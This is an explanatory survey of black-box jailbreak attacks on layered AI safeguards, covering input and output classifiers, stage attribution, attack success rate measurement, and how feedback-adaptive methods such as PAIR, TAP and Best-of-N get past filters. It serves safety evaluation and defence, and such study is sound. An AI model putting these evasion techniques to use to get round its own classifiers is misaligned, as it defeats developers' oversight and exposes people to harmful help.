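# Adaptive and non-adaptive black-box jailbreak attacks, and the order of attack steps against layered AI safeguards

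## What a layered safeguard is and what an attacker can see of it

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. People keep finding wordings that get around this training, so several companies now place separate checks before and after the model. An input classifier, often a smaller language model, scores each request and blocks the ones that look harmful. An output classifier does the same for each answer. The model and its checks together make up a safeguard pipeline.

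Such pipelines are based on defence in depth, an old principle in computer security in which an attacker has to get past several imperfect barriers in a row. Safety researchers often picture the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, an image that goes back to the psychologist James Reason. Every slice has holes, and the stack works as long as the holes do not line up. The second classifier therefore adds little if the same disguise fools both classifiers.

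Developers use the term "layered safeguard" for more than filters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies it to alignment training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six places where a defence can be added, including the model's training, a step that rewrites requests before the model reads them, and a step that revises answers before the user reads them. Most research on attacking layered systems concerns a simpler arrangement of an input classifier, a model and an output classifier.

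### Two requests, three layers

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline of this kind and published some of its scores, which run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). One test request asked for advice on a chemical attack. The input classifier scored it 1.0000, above the threshold of 0.047, which is enough to block it before it reaches the model. When given the same request, the model refused. The output classifier scored that refusal 0.0007, below its threshold of 0.011, because a refusal is harmless text.

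A harmless request, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, might score 0.01. It passes, the model answers, the answer scores 0.002, and the user gets it unchanged. If the wording of the question had raised its score to 0.06, the pipeline would have blocked it even though the user had a good reason to ask.

The formal rule is short. Write $q$ for the request, $m(q)$ for the model's answer, $f_q$ and $f_r$ for the two classifiers' scores, and $t_q$ and $t_r$ for their thresholds. Then

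$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \ \text{ and } \ f_r(m(q)) < t_r \\ \text{nothing, or a stock refusal} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model's own refusals are part of $m(q)$, so they are not a separate condition here, and the pipeline releases a refusal like any other harmless answer. An attacker therefore needs the request to score below its threshold, the model to comply, and the answer to score below its own threshold. McKenzie and colleagues also count an attack as a success only if the answer is harmful in relation to the original question, however the attacker reworded it. An attack that waters the question down until it passes does not count if the answer is no longer useful.

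Checking only the request would miss many harmful ones. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early design that applied its defence only to requests flagged by a classifier. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, as safe. The final design applies the defence to every request and also checks the answer.

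Many chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier must score the answer before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer once the score crosses the threshold. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text, and for a while this looked like a successful jailbreak. Some newer systems use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it.

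### Thresholds and false refusals

Lowering a threshold makes the classifier block lower-scoring text in addition to everything it blocked before. Some of the newly blocked text is attacks. The rest is harmless, and blocking it raises the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system declines. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, so no threshold blocks every harmful text without also blocking some harmless text. A jailbreak aimed at a classifier is an attempt to move harmful text into the range where harmless text normally scores.

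This is why a model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the rate at which it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines both, since otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

McKenzie and colleagues first set a 15% limit on false refusals. They scored 4,000 harmless requests and the model's answers to them, kept the pairs of thresholds that stayed within the limit, and chose a pair that split the refusals about evenly between the two classifiers. Because the limit is high, the thresholds above are low, and even a slightly suspicious request or answer is blocked. They call 15% impractically high for most uses, and therefore generous to the defender. It is probably a little less generous than it sounds, because their harmless set includes questions chosen for being easy to refuse by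 mistake.

Anthropic's classifiers have varied widely in how much ordinary traffic they refuse. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of it. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it covered only chemical weapons; the same improved method, applied to the prototype's wider range of weapons, refused about 1.74%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.05% for a newer system. These reductions came partly from new thresholds, which only select a point on a classifier's trade-off between catching attacks and refusing ordinary traffic. They also came from better classifiers and training data, which improve that trade-off.

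### What the attacker can see

Attack papers differ a good deal in what they let the attacker know, and their results make sense only alongside that assumption.

With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the system's internals. At most, the attacker learns whether a classifier blocked the attempt. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the classifier's numerical scores and can compute how a change to the input would alter them. If a revised prompt lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.60 but is still blocked, a white-box attacker can see the progress, while a black-box attacker sees only two identical blocks. Some services offer access between these two levels, for example by returning the model's probabilities for each token.

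A separate matter is whether the attacker can tell the layers apart. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

| Access to the layers | What the attacker can query | Outcomes the attacker can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Each layer alone | For the input classifier, pass or block; for the model, compliance or refusal; for the output classifier, pass or block. Each result is visible whatever the other layers do |
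| Semi-separable | Only the whole pipeline | Four: the input classifier blocked the request; the model refused; the output classifier blocked the answer; the answer came through |
| Inseparable | Only the whole pipeline | Two: the answer came through, or it did not |

Separable access is worth studying, although McKenzie and colleagues point out that it is an odd assumption if taken literally, because an attacker who can query the model without its filters has no need to defeat them. Companies offer some classifiers as standalone services, and an attacker may have full access to a similar pipeline, prepare an attack there and then use it on the real target. Such a transfer attack can combine white-box, separable access to the similar pipeline with black-box, inseparable access to the target.

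In the semi-separable case the attacker has stage attribution, which means they know which layer blocked an attempt. How much they learn from a failure then depends on the layer. A block by the output classifier shows that the request got past the input classifier and that the model complied, so only the output classifier is left to get past. A refusal by the model shows that the input classifier let the request through. A block by the input classifier shows nothing about the later layers. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that the verdict of any input check cannot carry information about the model, because it comes before the system calls the model.

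Without stage attribution, an attacker who has beaten two layers out of three sees the same thing as one who has beaten none. The staged attack that McKenzie and colleagues built to exploit stage attribution succeeded on 71% of test requests, compared with 33% for a transfer version that did not use it.

Developers can unintentionally reveal which layer blocked a request. A fixed error message looks different from a refusal in the model's own words, and an early block may come back sooner than a late one. McKenzie and colleagues found in 2025 that deployed systems from Anthropic and OpenAI revealed the blocking layer, one openly and the other through indirect signs. They doubt that fully inseparable access is easy to achieve, citing past timing attacks on encryption, where attackers learned secrets from how long a computer took to reply. It is therefore more cautious for a defender to assume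 semi-separable access unless testing has shown otherwise.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer within its budget. In the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, slightly simplified, with $n$ requests, up to $K$ answers $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iK}$ to request $q_i$, and a judge $J$ that outputs 1 for a success,

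$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\right].$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rate counts goals rather than attacks. An attack that first works on the fortieth try gets the same credit as one that works immediately. Changing the test requests, the judge or the number of attempts can each alter the result enough to reverse a comparison.

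*Test requests.* McKenzie and colleagues ran one persuasion-based attack on StrongREJECT, a broad set of requests, and on ClearHarm, which contains only requests with no innocent use. Against their best pipeline, the attack scored 12% on StrongREJECT and 0% on ClearHarm. They attribute the gap to dual-use questions, which are easier to make look benign. But against a pipeline built on Llama Guard 4, an openly available classifier, the same attack scored 57% on StrongREJECT and 84% on ClearHarm, so which set is harder depends on the pipeline. Some test sets also contain requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from a well-known evaluation and found that only one clearly violated the relevant policy.

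An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge that scores the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 attempts as successes (96.0%). A language model asked whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had just translated the request back into English. McKenzie and colleagues use a strict standard, counting an answer as a success only if it gets top marks for being both specific and convincing.

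Even a decent judge can create differences that are not there. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Take two systems that both truly fail half the time. A judge with rates of 90% and 30% on the first system's answers reports an ASR of 60%. If its rates on the second system's answers are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, and the second system looks safer for no reason.

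If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead examines whether a successful prompt keeps working over repeated evaluations. By that measure, the attack success rate (ASR) can drop sharply as the number of repeats grows.

An ASR should therefore be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of a break within one attempt. On its chemical-weapons test, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If every request carried the same 1.4% risk and attempts were independent, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about half the time. Requests differ, and some may never work, so an attacker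 who only repeats requests is likely to succeed less often than that. An attacker who learns from failures could do better.

### Universal jailbreaks

An ASR also doesn't show whether the attacker needed a new trick for each request. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of requests in a domain. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once.

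Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because non-experts might use them. Sharma and colleagues have in mind someone attempting something like a chemical weapon. Such a person needs specific help at many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a method that works only now and then is of limited use. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer to all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak pushes the 60% towards 100%, which removes the protection of having many steps. It is also reusable, so whoever finds it can pass it on to others, who don't have to repeat the search.

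A test for universality checks whether one method can get answers to several questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people succeeded on all eight, so each of their jailbreaks would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on those questions. Anthropic judged only one of the four universal and another borderline, while the other two did not meet the criteria.

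Such jailbreaks are much harder to find in some systems than in others. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in every system they examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but for biological misuse the time they needed rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured the price of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took under 300 dollars, while FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Given AISI's record, this is best read as showing only that those two models withstood the effort spent. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate each jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, much as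 security teams already rate software flaws.

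## What makes an attack adaptive

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In one, the attacker uses the target's earlier responses to choose the next attempt. In the other, the attacker designs the attack to beat a particular defence. An attack can be adaptive in either sense without the other, so two papers can give the same attack opposite labels.

Two papers differ on whether using Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) counts as an adaptive attack. In TAP, one language model writes many versions of a request, another scores the target's replies, and the search continues from the versions that scored best. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counts TAP as adaptive because it uses the target's replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists TAP among the generic attacks that people run on small budgets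 against defences the attacks were not built for, and does not accept such tests as adaptive.

To avoid this confusion, an attack can be called feedback-adaptive if the attacker uses earlier responses to choose the next attempt, and defence-aware if the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also distinguishes the two, listing them as separate gaps in its own tests.

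The least familiar combination is an attack that is defence-aware but gets no feedback. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied an attacker who knows how a defender trained a detector for manipulated images but cannot access the detector. The attacker trains a similar detector, prepares images that fool it, and uses them on the real system. Against one detector, 90% of the handwritten-digit images they prepared this way also worked on a separately trained copy.

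| | No feedback from the target | Feedback from the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Not designed for the defence** | Independent persuasive paraphrases of a request, as McKenzie and colleagues ran them | An attacker model that reads each reply and rewrites its prompt, without knowing which defence is in place, in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* |
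| **Designed for the defence** | Images prepared on a stand-in detector, by Carlini and Wagner | Automated searches that Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned for each defence |

Some attacks fall between categories. McKenzie and colleagues prepared their transfer attack on a stand-in pipeline, as in an attack without feedback, but they picked the best attack strings by trying them on the target's own components.

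### From image classifiers to language models

The defence-aware sense comes from research on image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. By 2017 several groups had proposed ways to detect these pictures. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and found that six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Attacks tailored to each detector evaded all ten.

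A first attempt to tailor an attack to a defence can fail and make the defence look fairly robust when it isn't. One detector ran each image through many randomised versions of the classifier and flagged the image if the versions disagreed. It caught 75% of the images that a strong general-purpose attack produced from handwritten digits, and 95% of those produced from small colour photographs. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for this detector largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that their search was using a misleading measure of progress. After they changed the measure to reward fooling many randomised versions at once, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

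*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set out what became the classic definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker builds the attack after the defender has fully specified the defence, uses knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the stated threat model. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account.

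Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven of the defences relied on spoiling the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to an image would do most to mislead the classifier. They worked around this and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The gradient is a form of feedback, and they used their knowledge of each defence to restore it, so their attacks were adaptive in both senses.

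By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen of these defences and got past every one. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. In this sense, an algorithm is adaptive only to the extent that it fits a given defence.

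Researchers then applied the same standard to language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) presents attacks designed for each of eight defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The attacks broke all eight defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also uses "adaptive" for attacks that take account of the deployed defence.

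Good tests of this kind are harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains that an image attack has a precise goal, a wrong label, and that a computer can search for it by making many tiny changes to the image. There is no formula for deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful. Text also changes a whole token at a time, which makes gradients less useful for finding good changes. When the paper was written, people still found the worst inputs for language models, although automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers.

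Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences for language models and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. They used existing general methods, but with a larger budget, and they chose and tuned a method for each defence. Software did most of the searching, which partly contradicts the 2020 verdict that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but people still decided which search to run.

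### Fixed attempts and attempts that depend on responses

Feedback has a simpler definition, because it concerns only what happens during the run. Suppose an attacker has $N$ attempts at one harmful request. Write $q_t$ for the attempt at step $t$ and $z_t$ for what the attacker sees in return, which may be a full reply, a stock refusal or just the fact that nothing came through. In a non-adaptive run, the attacker fixes the whole list

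$$q_1, q_2, \dots, q_N$$

before seeing any response. The attacker may draw the list at random, as long as the responses have no influence on the draw. In a feedback-adaptive run, each attempt is a function of the history so far:

$$q_t = A(q_1, z_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, z_{t-1}),$$

where $A$ is the attacker's rule for choosing what to send next, possibly with a random element. A non-adaptive run is the special case in which $A$ ignores every $z$. With the same budget, the best feedback-adaptive attack is therefore at least as good as the best non-adaptive one. A particular feedback-adaptive attack can still be worse, for instance if it keeps refining an idea that was never going to work.

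Retrying until something works does not make an attack feedback-adaptive. An attacker might prepare forty paraphrases of a request, send them in order and stop at the first success. The responses affect only when the attacker stops, not what the paraphrases say. Stopping early saves queries but leaves the ASR unchanged, because the attack succeeds exactly when at least one of the forty works, just as it would if all forty were sent at once.

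*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) makes the same distinction. It counts repeated paraphrasing as non-adaptive, even though the paraphrasing continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Its experiments also suggest a practical check, which is whether giving attackers more information changes their results. Letting attackers see the model's probabilities for each token did not change the non-adaptive results, because those attackers did not use the probabilities.

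An attacker can rewrite its prompt after each failure without being adaptive. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, the attacker model gets up to ten tries and receives a verdict after each one. The run ends at the first success, so the verdicts add no information for an attacker that is still trying. It can learn only from the wording of the replies. A second version of the test hid the replies. That attacker still rewrote its prompt after each failure, but it could have written all ten attempts in advance, so its run was non-adaptive by the formal definition. On one of the two models tested, it kept most of the benefit of the extra attempts.

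*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker as one who revises the prompt after each failure and gradually learns where the defence's boundaries lie. An attacker who cannot see the replies revises the prompt without learning those boundaries. Papers that report a single figure for "adaptive" attacks often combine these two kinds of attack.

A yes-or-no verdict is more useful when the attacker can also use it on later requests. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats choosing from a collection of ready-made jailbreaks as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler finding out which slot machine pays best. The attacker learns only whether each try produced a harmful answer, and uses these results to choose the next jailbreak. The attack is feedback-adaptive because the sequence of jailbreaks depends on earlier results, even though each jailbreak is fixed.

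### The main families by the feedback they use

The persuasive paraphrases in the table come from a method called PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts). McKenzie and colleagues used it for 40 independent tries at each request. They ran Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt, in the same way. Both methods are non-adaptive because the results of earlier tries don't affect later ones.

PAP is easy to misclassify as adaptive because it often relies on a language model to write the paraphrases. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, put persuasion in their "most adaptive" tier of black-box attacks, alongside methods that do read the target's replies. A figure caption in Franco's study calls PAP "feedback-driven" but then explains that it uses no feedback from the target. PAP succeeded in 7.6% of attempts against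 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, not far below TAP's 8.8%, and a reader who mistook PAP for a feedback method would wrongly attribute its success to feedback instead of persuasion.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model uses the target's latest reply to rewrite the prompt. A refusal that gives a reason can be more useful to the attacker than a stock message. TAP also uses replies, but it follows several lines of attack at once and drops those that score badly.

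Evolutionary search keeps the better attempts in a population and produces variations on them, so it needs a way to rank failures. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a judge model rates the harm in the target's replies from 0 to 5. The search can then rank a partly harmful answer above a flat refusal, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would count both as failures.

Reinforcement learning also uses scores, but it changes the attacker model itself. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used, a language model proposes attacks and receives scores for them, and training adjusts its weights so that it proposes better ones. Whether such an attack is feedback-adaptive depends on the run. If someone trains the attacker model on one system, freezes it and has it write a fixed list of prompts for another, the run against the second system is non-adaptive.

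Human testers can use anything they notice, including the tone of a refusal or a detail the model should not have mentioned, so the feedback they get from the model is hard to measure. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario they attacked, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

Feedback can also be wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) covers attackers who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. They cannot check a leaked text against the original, so they rely on a judge's guess about whether it is genuine. A jailbreaker who lacks the expertise to tell a correct answer from a plausible one has a similar problem, and may use the remaining attempts to refine a prompt that produces wrong answers.

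### How much a yes-or-no response can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what an attacker can learn from each response. Suppose the attacker sees only whether an attempt passed or failed, and let $p$ be the probability of a pass given everything the attacker already knows. The response then carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This quantity is the binary entropy, and it measures how uncertain the result is beforehand. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

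If half of all attempts pass, each response carries up to 1 bit. If one in a thousand passes, the sum is

$$0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

The first term comes from a pass, which is rare but gives the attacker almost 10 bits of information. The second comes from a block, which gives almost no information because the attacker expected it.

| Share of attempts that pass | Most that one response can teach, on average | Responses needed for one bit, at best |
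|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | about 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | about 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 88 |

An attacker may learn much less than this ceiling allows. If a model complies at random half the time whatever the wording, each result carries a full bit of information, but none of it shows which wording works better. The ceiling also doesn't limit success, since an attacker can get through by luck on the first try without having learned anything.

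Richer responses raise the limit on how much an attacker can learn from each query. With stage attribution, an attacker can tell four outcomes apart, so a response can carry up to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the text of a reply can carry more. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how showing attackers more information changed the number of queries they needed, for jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding the token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. They counted a jailbreak as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the answer as harmful in any category. This is a loose standard, so the comparison between the settings is more useful than the absolute numbers.

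A strict input classifier removes most of this advantage, even from an attacker with stage attribution. Suppose it blocks 999 attempts in 1,000 and always returns the same message. The attacker can tell apart three outcomes among the attempts that get past it, but so few get through that the ceiling rises only from 0.011 to about 0.013 bits per response.

Feedback therefore helps an attacker least when a filter blocks nearly everything. It also helps little when nearly everything passes, but then the attacker doesn't need it. Its value depends on the pass rate of the attempts the attacker actually sends. A filter that stops almost all plainly harmful requests may still let through about half of the borderline ones, and its responses to those are much less predictable. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that a defence can slow an attacker's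 learning from failed attempts, as well as make each attempt less likely to succeed.

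## How much feedback adds to repeated attempts

An attacker who learns nothing from failures can still succeed by trying many times. Any estimate of how much feedback adds must therefore use repeated attempts without feedback as its baseline.

### Repetition alone

An attacker whose independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$ gets at least one success in $N$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

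With $p$ at 5%, forty attempts give about an 87% chance of success, because $0.95^{40}$ is about 0.13.

This treats all requests as equally hard. Suppose instead that the attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt on half of the requests and never succeeds on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but the attack success rate after $N$ attempts is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.9^N)$, which never passes 50%.

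| Attempts per request | ASR if every request has a 5% chance | ASR if half have 10% and half have 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 40 | 87% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The two systems look identical in a test with one attempt per request. For a given average success rate per attempt, the ASR after several attempts is highest when all requests are equally hard.

On real systems, an attack is more likely to succeed on some requests than on others. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports results for Best-of-N, the attack that makes random changes to a prompt. Against Gemma-2-9B, a small open model with no added defence, 4.28% of individual attempts succeeded. If every request had that chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts at each would have broken about 99% of requests, but they broke 62%. The other 38% may still be breakable, because 100 attempts with a 3% chance of success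 each will all fail about 5% of the time.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this unevenness with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after many attempts $N$ falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are very hard to break. With $\alpha = 0.4$, about 40% of the unbroken requests remain after ten times as many attempts, so if 60% of all requests were broken after 100 attempts, about 84% would be broken after 1,000. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

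The decline is slow because attempts succeed early on the easy requests, leaving mostly hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes the same point about repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems as well as jailbreaks. The Beta model assumes that attempts eventually succeed on every request, so it cannot produce the plateau in the table.

Unevenness can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the text did worse than another method after one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

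The formula applies only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that one attack in its own tests mistakenly sent the same text every time to a model set to give its most likely answer, so a hundred attempts amounted to little more than one.

The table also suggests that an attacker can do without feedback and keep repeating the same attack if every request has some chance of success. Feedback could matter if the current attack never works on half the requests, because the attacker then needs a different one. The target's replies may help the attacker find it, but so may trying varied approaches blindly.

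### Why the headline gaps do not measure feedback

The best-known evidence for adaptive attacks comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose tailored attacks defeated most of 12 published defences. Some defences add instructions to the prompt or train the model further. Others use a separate filter model, or a check that relies on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. The team attacked eight defences with both an automated search and human participants, and the other four with reinforcement learning. They also used a gradient-based method on one of those four. Ten of the tests covered prompt injection and two covered jailbreaks.

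One of the defences is MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents. The automated search reached 96%.

The 94-point gap between those two figures combines the effects of feedback, effort, knowledge of the defence and a different attack. The fixed attack uses a prewritten template. The search generated its own text, made up to 800 queries per task, and used the target's output and a score to improve later attempts. Nasr and colleagues had also picked the method they thought most likely to beat the defence. Part of the gap may even come from the choice of tasks, since the fixed template scored 5% on the tasks they used.

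The gap is similar when the models have no added defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed template succeeded on 30% of tasks and the search on 100%, with a median of 13 queries to the search's first success. Against GPT-5 Mini, the template succeeded on 0% and the search on 75%. Knowledge of a defence cannot explain these differences. Feedback might explain them, but so might the larger number of attempts or the better-written text. The comparison includes no run in which the template attack gets 800 varied attempts or the search continues without seeing its results.

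Their test of MELON comes closer to isolating one cause. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request, and raises a flag if the agent takes the same actions both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template had an ASR of 23%. The search reached 76% without information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of its design. Knowing the defence therefore added 19 points for an attacker who already had feedback and a large budget. The earlier 53-point gain can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the search also involved more effort and a different attack. The test covers only one defence on one model, and an attack that already succeeds 76% of the time can gain at most 24 points.

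The human results need similar care because participants had rich feedback from watching the agent's actions, but there were also many participants. They did not know whether a defence was in place, so their success did not depend on knowing its design. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the difference between people and the search came from counting the people as one attacker.

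Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that running several searches in parallel would help more than making one search longer. If so, past a certain point a fresh start is worth more than further feedback. They were testing whether the defences hold against a determined attacker, so they didn't need to know which of the attacker's advantages led to success. That distinction matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to hide information, limit attempts or keep a design secret.

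### Ten attempts with and without the replies

The most direct comparison of feedback with repetition is *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, by Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji. They tested attacks on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the static test, each model received each benchmark prompt once. In the adaptive test, a third small model, Mistral-7B, wrote its own prompts and had up to ten attempts at each behaviour.

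They compared the undefended models with three defences. The self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The layered defence uses both ideas, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context, replacing the answer with a refusal if it looks harmful. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals for Qwen.

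| Defence | Qwen, static ASR | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, static ASR | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% [28.9, 39.5] | 74.3% [69.1, 78.9] | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% [18.9, 28.4] | 60.3% [54.7, 65.7] | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% [16.2, 25.2] | 56.7% [51.0, 62.2] | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% [6.8, 13.5] | 45.0% [39.5, 50.7] | 4.0% | 11.7% |

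The layered defence had the lowest ASR throughout, although its lead over the self-reminder under adaptive attack on Llama could have been due to chance. Most of its advantage came from rereading the answer. On Qwen, the prompt changes alone would have left the static ASR at 18.3%. The layered defence also raised false refusals on a set of safe questions written to sound dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

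The increases are large, but smaller than the repeated-attempt formula would give if all behaviours were equally hard. Ten independent attempts at 34% each would succeed 98% of the time, but the attacker, who had feedback, reached 74%. For the layered defence, the formula gives 64% and the attacker reached 45%. Some behaviours are evidently much harder than others, and feedback did not make up for that difference.

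To separate feedback from repetition, Bayoumi and colleagues ran the hidden-reply version of the attack on Qwen for a random sample of 100 behaviours.

| Behaviours defeated, out of 100 | Static | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Qwen | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defence | 11 | 41 | 48 |

On the undefended model, the ASR rose by 39 points from the static test to the full attack, and 37 of those points (about 95%) needed no replies. Under the layered defence, it rose by 37 points, of which 30 (about 81%) needed no replies.

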